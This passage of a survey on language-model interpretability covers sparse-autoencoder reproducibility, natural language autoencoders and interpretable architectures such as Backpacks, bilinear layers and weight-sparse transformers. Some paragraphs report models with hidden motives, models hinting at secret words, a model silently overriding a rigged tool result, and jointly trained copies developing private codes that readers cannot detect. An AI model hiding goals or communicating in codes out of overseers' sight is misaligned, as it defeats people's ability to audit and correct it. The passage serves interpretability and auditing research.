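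Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose showed in 2025 that two SAEs trained on the same model and data can end up with substantially different entries if they start from different random numbers. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues partially defend SAEs in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026). They trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 entries, and counted an entry as reappearing in another SAE if its direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with a direction in that SAE.

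On average, an entry reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. Many entries were stable, reappearing in nearly every run, while a smaller group reappeared in almost none. Removing the stable entries hurt reconstruction and next-word prediction much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable entries mostly responded to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation.

The unstable entries were more than noise, because together they covered much the same region of the space in every run. This region had fewer effective dimensions than the one the stable entries covered. Its axes differed between runs, much as a rotation changes the units of a hidden state without changing the information in it. A feature like the ring of weekdays may have no single correct set of directions.

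Even a stable entry may be the wrong unit, because the sparsity penalty is the same in every run and a composite entry such as "blue square" could reappear every time. An entry with a plausible name may also be the wrong unit. Gerasimov and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which SAEs trained on transformers with random weights still produced entries with plausible names.

Reproducibility also depends on how much data an SAE is trained on. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small datasets with SAEs trained on 500 million tokens. For Gemma 2 2B, a BatchTopK SAE trained on 5 million tokens was already close to the full version in reconstruction, but only 2% of its entries strictly matched. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. This doesn't contradict the 75% reported by Gerasimov and colleagues, who used a looser matching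 rule and different models and SAE designs. But the result shows that reconstruction can level off long before the entries stabilize. In several settings, names even predicted activity better for SAEs trained on less data.

Ghosh and colleagues also prove that SAEs trained on different amounts of data converge on the same entries, provided there is only one best dictionary and training finds it. The first condition is doubtful if many sets of axes describe a region equally well. Another approach is to keep only entries that repeatedly prove useful. Martin-Linares and Ling retrained a roughly 65,000-entry Matryoshka SAE seven times, each time carrying over the encoder directions of the entries that contributed most to the language model's predictions. They ended up with a core of 197 entries.

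### Describing a hidden state in English

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) replaces the dictionary with ordinary English. The method uses two modified copies of the language model. The verbalizer receives a hidden state in place of a word's embedding and describes it in a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor reads only this description and produces a vector, which should be as close as possible to the original state.

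The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbalizer learns by reinforcement. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of a state, and training makes the ones that led to better reconstructions more likely. Reconstruction error can be low even when the text is unreadable or false. To keep the text readable, the researchers first trained both copies on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written of the text before each state. During the reinforcement stage, they penalised the verbalizer for moving too far from its starting style. The reconstructions explained about 30% to 40% of the variation in the states after training on the summaries, and 60% to 80% for three Claude models after the reinforcement stage.

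The descriptions can mention something the model has not yet written. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the description of its state at the end of that line repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" and related words in the description to fit "mouse" instead, passed both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two resulting vectors to the model's state. When the change was strong enough, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and about half the time it switched to the new rhyme. Replacing the whole state with the edited reconstruction did not change the rhyme.

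The edited description contained the word "mouse", so the change might simply have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoided this problem by changing a word in the description where neither the original nor its replacement was a possible answer. A user asked for an odd number, but the instructions said that even numbers earned a reward, and the model usually gave an even one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd numbers more common.

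Descriptions and attribution graphs can also support each other. In one test, a rigged tool returned 492 for a sum that equals 491, and Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out the answer before it used the tool. An attribution graph then showed that an entry for "ends in 91", active from the original question, outweighed an entry for "ends in 92" from the tool's result.

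Because the verbalizer is a full language model, it might read information that isn't stored as a direction, such as the positions that the small GRUs recorded as size, but it can also add inferences of its own. Each description covers one state at one layer, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that the method currently can't show how representations combine across layers or what algorithm a model uses. A description might show that a state contains "rabbit" without explaining how the model arrived at it.

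### False claims and private codes

Many claims in the descriptions are false. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), one description attributed the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" to a text that did not contain it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims about the text was substantial and stayed roughly flat during training. Most of the false claims were related to the text's subject. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, a description named a source that the passage never mentioned. Claims were more often true when they concerned general themes rather than specific details, and when they recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens.

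Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, used the same kind of training on Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models. The descriptions became more useful for predicting the models' behaviour but contained more and more unsupported details. Chen slowed this increase by scoring each description on the whole range of states it could fit instead of on a single reconstructed vector.

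The two copies might also develop a private code, in which words have meanings other than their ordinary ones. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse. But translation preserves false statements as well as true ones, so if the name of a Korean king serves as a signal for "Korean history", it can still do so in French.

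*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found codes of this kind in experiments on artificial data, where the true content of each state was known. Pairs trained together consistently developed false wording that the reconstruction depended on, and two natural changes to the training failed to prevent it. Released models may behave differently, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a hint of the same effect in Claude. Deleting a false claim from a description hurt reconstruction more if the claim was related to the text than if it was not.

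### Does a good description explain anything?

Šekrst and Geld argue that even a perfect reconstruction would show only that a description identifies a state, not that it explains what the state does. They imagine a description that lists apologetic words that activate the state, such as "sorry", and then adds that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. The list may be enough to rebuild the vector, so the added claim could be false without lowering the score, as long as its wording doesn't move the reconstruction away from the original. An intervention such as the one with Texas and California tests what a state does, because a wrong explanation would predict the wrong answer.

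In the experiments with "rabbit" and "reward", editing the descriptions changed the model's behaviour. Šekrst and Geld accept that the edited words picked out states that mattered. But they point out that the evidence for this came from the interventions, and that the reconstruction score would have been just as high for a wrong account of the same state. Anthropic advises reading descriptions for their themes and checking findings with other methods. Šekrst and Geld reply that such checks are hardest where people most want to use the method, for example to find out whether a model believes it is being tested, which researchers can't observe directly.

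The argument is sound, but the descriptions do contain information from the hidden state that isn't in the prompt. *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina et al., 2026) reports an experiment on models that had learned to hint at a secret word without saying it. Models with different secrets received the same prompt, which contained none of the secret words. The descriptions named the model's own secret word at 12% to 25% of positions, and another model's word at no more than 2.8%.

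Descriptions can also provide useful leads in an investigation. Anthropic gave an automated auditor a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that had acquired a hidden motive in training. Without access to the training data, the auditor found the motive in 12% to 15% of attempts with the descriptions and in less than 3% with other tools.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) reports tests with known answers. In the first tests, Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model, guessed a blogger's age group, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's writer. For almost every wording of the question, it did better with descriptions of its own hidden states than with the text. Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model, did much better than Qwen from the text alone. The descriptions therefore brought out information that Qwen's states contained but its ordinary answers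 did not use.

Another test measured whether the descriptions could show why the model had made a mistake. Qwen saw 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct answer marked, then one with a wrong answer marked. When it chose a wrong answer, the descriptions had to show whether the mark was responsible. Scores rose early in training but did not improve with more training or with any of Bazzani and Mossing's changes to the method. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that a hidden state may hold little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances. If so, descriptions will be weakest on the causal questions that an explanation has to answer.

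Bazzani and Mossing had more success in reducing false claims. A short final stage of training that rewarded true claims and penalised false ones made the descriptions substantially more accurate. When they used the same rewards and penalties throughout training, the descriptions became vague instead. They also found that after the first 100 of 500 training steps, the descriptions became worse at indicating when a book was written and at naming a plausible method behind Qwen's answers to maths problems, even as the reconstructions continued to improve.

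## Can a language model be built so that it is easier to explain?

Researchers can restrict a language model's form or training so that some of its parts are readable from the start. Probes, sparse autoencoders and written descriptions instead start from a finished model, whose training rewarded good predictions whether or not anyone could read its hidden states. Backpack models restrict how a word can affect the output, bilinear layers restrict the kind of nonlinearity, and weight-sparse transformers restrict the number of connections. Barez and colleagues treat interpretability by design as a matter of degree, because such models are easier to analyse but still not immediately understandable.

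### Backpack models

Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues (2023) introduced this design in *Backpack Language Models*. Every word in the vocabulary has several sense vectors, usually 16, which stay the same in every sentence. To predict the word after position $i$, the model adds up the sense vectors of all the words so far:

$$o_i = \sum_j \sum_\ell \alpha_{\ell i j}\, C(x_j)_\ell$$

Here $C(x_j)_\ell$ is sense $\ell$ of word $x_j$, and $\alpha_{\ell i j}$ is its weight, which is never negative. Multiplying $o_i$ by a fixed matrix gives a score for every possible next word. Because this step is linear, each sense vector contributes its own fixed list of scores, scaled by its weight. One sense of "science" gives high scores to "fiction" and "denial", another to "replication" and "citation", and another to "settled".

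Each of these weights applies to a vector that depends on only one word, whereas an LSTM's attention weights apply to mixtures of words.

The design doesn't explain how the network chooses the weights, as negation shows. Suppose one sense of "good" raises the score of "recommended" by 2, another lowers it by 1, and the senses of "so" and "not" don't affect it. In "so good", weights of 0.9 and 0.1 on the two senses of "good" give $1.8 - 0.1 = 1.7$. In "not good", weights of 0.1 and 0.9 give $0.2 - 0.9 = -0.7$. The model can't reverse a sense, because weights are never negative, but it can give more weight to a different one. Hewitt and colleagues similarly argue that a sum can handle negation if the necessary vectors are available and the network that computes the weights recognises the negation.

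The interaction between "not" and "good" therefore takes place in the weights, which an ordinary transformer computes from the whole text. A Backpack shows exactly how much each sense added to a score, but explaining why "not" shifted the weights is as hard as explaining any other transformer. The shifting matters for performance. In a shorter training run, a model with one sense per word had a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 38.6, compared with 26.0 for a model with 16.

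Fixed vectors also make some causal tests simple. Hewitt and colleagues noticed that sense 10 of many job titles, such as "nurse" and "CEO", favoured the stereotypical pronoun. They measured bias on prompts such as "My CEO said that" by dividing the probability of the more likely pronoun, "he" or "she", by the probability of the other. An unbiased model would score 1. Setting sense 10 of the job titles to zero lowered the average ratio from 4.34 to 2.88, and choosing the best reduction for each job lowered it to 2.16. In an ordinary transformer, removing a gender direction from the job's embedding lowered the ratio only from 7.02 to 6.72.

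Finding out what sense 10 contributes required no learned map, and the same edit applies wherever the word occurs. The remaining bias could come from other senses or from the weights, since the transformer that computes the weights still reads "nurse". Not every sense has a clear theme. *Multilinguality as Sense Adaptation* (2026), which uses the design to adapt models to other languages, notes that its senses are not discrete, interpretable categories. Hewitt and colleagues themselves say that Backpacks are not inherently interpretable, and that they believe no architecture is.

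### Bilinear layers

A bilinear layer makes interactions easier to read inside the network. Many current transformers have feedforward layers that multiply two vectors unit by unit, after passing one of them through a nonlinear function. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, studied layers that leave out that function:

$$g(x) = (Wx) \odot (Vx), \qquad g_a(x) = \sum_{i,j} w_{ai}\, v_{aj}\, x_i x_j$$

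Every output is a weighted sum of products of two inputs. The weight of each pair is $w_{ai} v_{aj}$, which anyone can calculate without running the model. SPEX, by contrast, has to estimate interactions separately for each text.

The full set of pair weights forms a three-way table, or tensor. With 512 inputs and 512 outputs it has about 134 million entries, far too many to read. Pearce and colleagues therefore choose one output direction at a time, which leaves a matrix of pair weights, and split this matrix into eigenvectors $v_k$ with eigenvalues $\lambda_k$:

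$$\text{output} = \sum_k \lambda_k (v_k \cdot x)^2$$

If only a few eigenvalues are large, a few directions account for most of the output. For example, let $n$ be 1 if the current word is "not" and 0 otherwise, and let $b$ be 1 if the text so far favours a negative next word and −1 if it favours a positive one. A layer that should raise positive words after "not" in a negative context can compute

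$$nb = \tfrac{1}{4}(n + b)^2 - \tfrac{1}{4}(n - b)^2$$

Without "not", the two squares are equal and cancel. With "not" and a negative context, the first term is 1 and the second is 0.

Pearce and colleagues found a circuit much like this in a six-layer model trained on children's stories. One output feature was active at words such as "not" and made words such as "good" more likely. Its strongest interactions paired features for negation with features that favoured negative words. Two eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66, stood out from the rest, and the output calculated from their eigenvectors alone had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's actual activity.

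They picked this example by hand, but the pattern was common. For most features in models with up to 335 million parameters, two eigenvectors were enough for a correlation above 0.75, measured on inputs where the feature was active.

The features came from sparse autoencoders, so a bilinear layer does not solve spread-out encoding. The choice of autoencoder also affects how simple the layer looks. When Pearce and colleagues trained an autoencoder for 16 times as long, the average correlation rose from 0.17 to 0.59, although the reconstruction error hardly changed.

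The tensor also describes only one layer. Two bilinear layers in a row can multiply four inputs together, and six layers can multiply 64. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (2026) extends the approach to attention by replacing the usual attention weights with the product of two linear patterns. A tensor can then describe a whole transformer, although for a deep network it can be impractical to write out in full.

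Within one layer, researchers don't need a separate causal test of the tensor, because it is the layer's computation in another form. But whether a feature affects the final answer also depends on the later layers, so researchers would have to intervene to find out.

### Transformers with most weights at zero

Training can also discourage a network from spreading a feature over many units. In the earlier example of two rotated features, a plural detector worked equally well with weights $(1, 0)$ or $(0.71, 0.71)$. If the network is allowed only a few nonzero weights, $(1, 0)$ is better because it uses one connection instead of two.

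Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI applied this idea in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually tightened this limit until only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. They also limited how many units could be active, though much less strictly.

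They then looked for the parts responsible for 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of parts that kept the error below a fixed level when they froze all the other parts at their average values. These sets of parts, or circuits, were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary transformers with the same overall loss.

One circuit decides whether a Python string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. It has 12 nodes (neurons and channels) and nine connections, and works in two steps:

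1. The first feedforward layer computes two values at the opening mark. One is positive for either kind of mark, so it detects a quotation. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first value to find the opening mark and copies the second value from it. The sign of the copied value determines which closing mark the model predicts.

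Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over the whole text, and a later head treats the list as nested if the average is high enough. This explanation predicts that the model will mistake long nested lists for flat ones. In 10 tokens, two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 and one gives 0.1, so a threshold of 0.15 separates nested lists from flat ones. But two opening brackets in 40 tokens give an average of only 0.05, which is below the threshold.

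The complete model did make this mistake. It also wrongly predicted two closing brackets for a flat list when Gao and colleagues put an unmatched opening bracket in a comment before it. This is stronger evidence than a good score on the original task, because the circuit predicted failures on inputs that were not used to find it.

Gao and colleagues also checked that removing a circuit from the full model severely damaged its performance on the task. However, freezing the parts outside the circuit at their average values is a fairly lenient test. If those parts don't matter, one should be able to give them any values they take on ordinary text without hurting performance, and early results suggested that this stricter test was much harder to pass. In larger circuits, some concepts were also spread over several nodes that had other functions.

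### How much of a sparse model is readable?

The 20 tasks cover only a small part of what these models do. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, instead sampled single nonzero weights from the feedforward layers. They removed each weight, recorded which predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. One weight mattered near words such as "called" and "shouted".

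A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else recovered at most 25%. In the model from Gao and colleagues, 15% of the sampled weights had rules that reliably passed on new text. In a smaller pair of models with the same architecture, the share was 9.6% in the sparse model and 1.5% in the ordinary one. Sparsity clearly helps, but most of the nonzero weights still had no short rule that worked.

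A network may also keep mixing features despite a restriction meant to prevent it. In 2022 Nelson Elhage and colleagues tried an activation function that makes a strongly active neuron suppress the others. More neurons became interpretable, but Barez and colleagues explain that the suppressed neurons still carried mixtures of features at low strength, which a later normalisation step could amplify.

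Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) block this route in *Sparse Transformer* by setting the weaker neurons to exactly zero. In each feedforward layer of their main model, only the eight most active of 8,192 neurons can affect the output. A language model described what activated each of 100 neurons, then used the description to predict when the neuron would be active in new examples. Its predictions were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for neurons in an ordinary transformer with the same loss and 50% for guessing. The sparse model has only five layers and was trained on children's stories, so neurons in a model trained on more varied text might be harder to describe.

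### What it costs

The price of these restrictions varies enormously.

| Design | Largest scale tested | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Backpack | 170 million parameters | 46 million more parameters than an ordinary transformer with the same loss |
| Bilinear layers | 335 million parameters trained from scratch, 1.1 billion converted | About 6% more training data for the same loss |
| Weight-sparse transformer | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | 100 to 1,000 times as much compute |

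The Backpack also scored lower on a standard grammar test, with 76.3% against 81.9% for the ordinary transformer, and Hewitt and colleagues do not know whether the design would remain competitive at larger sizes. Bilinear layers are practical for ordinary use. When trained for the same time, rather than on the same amount of data, they did about as well as the usual kind. Pearce and colleagues also converted an existing model, TinyLlama, by gradually removing the extra nonlinearity during further training. Its loss was about 0.05 higher than that of TinyLlama given the same further training without conversion.

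Weight-sparse models are inefficient partly because graphics processors are designed to multiply full blocks of numbers, so scattered zeros save little computation. Gao and colleagues do not expect such models ever to be as efficient as ordinary ones.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes Steerling-8B, a much larger model with 8 billion parameters. It shows that readable parts need not require such a large sacrifice. Between the transformer and the final output, a module expresses the hidden state as a sum of contributions from named concepts and a remainder, so the score of each possible word splits exactly into these parts. Steerling-8B is also trained to fill in masked words, so masking a word to measure its influence produces the kind of input it was trained on.

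On average, Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of open models of similar size that had used 2 to 16 times as much compute. That comparison can't separate the effect of the module from the effect of less training. But in smaller experiments with and without the module, the module reduced performance only slightly, and the reduction did not grow with scale. As with Backpacks, though, an exact sum at the last step doesn't explain how the transformer before it combined "not" and "good".

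### Models built for study

The drawbacks of weight sparsity matter less if researchers study sparse models rather than use them to replace ordinary ones. Gao and colleagues hope to build a series of sparse models up to the ability of GPT-3, a model from 2020, and use their circuits as a guide to what to look for in stronger models. This would help only if ordinary models use similar circuits. Ordinary transformers of similar ability also misjudged long nested lists, which is some evidence that they do, although two models can share a weakness for different reasons.

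Gao and colleagues tested the connection more directly by training a sparse model together with learned maps, called bridges, to and from an ordinary model's hidden states. When they changed the quotation-mark value in the sparse model and used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to write a single mark where a double one belonged. A similar edit for another task had a weaker effect. The researchers had trained the bridges to translate whole states, not to produce these changes, so the results are more convincing than a swap along a direction trained for the purpose. But the results cover only two simple tasks, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that stronger models may do complex things in ways that have no simple description.

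Readable models can also be useful for testing interpretability methods, even if larger models work differently. In the main model of *Sparse Transformer*, each feedforward layer's output is a sum of eight known vectors, which is the kind of structure a sparse autoencoder should recover. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina trained a sparse autoencoder with the correct dictionary size and number of active entries, but the average cosine similarity between each true vector and its closest entry was only 0.465. A transcoder, which works from the layer's input instead of its output, reached 0.709.

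They also trained an ordinary feedforward layer to imitate the sparse one, and each of its neurons mixed about 150 of the sparse layer's neurons. This shows how a readable computation can become unreadable when a network compresses it, but it doesn't show that ordinary training produces mixed neurons in the same way.
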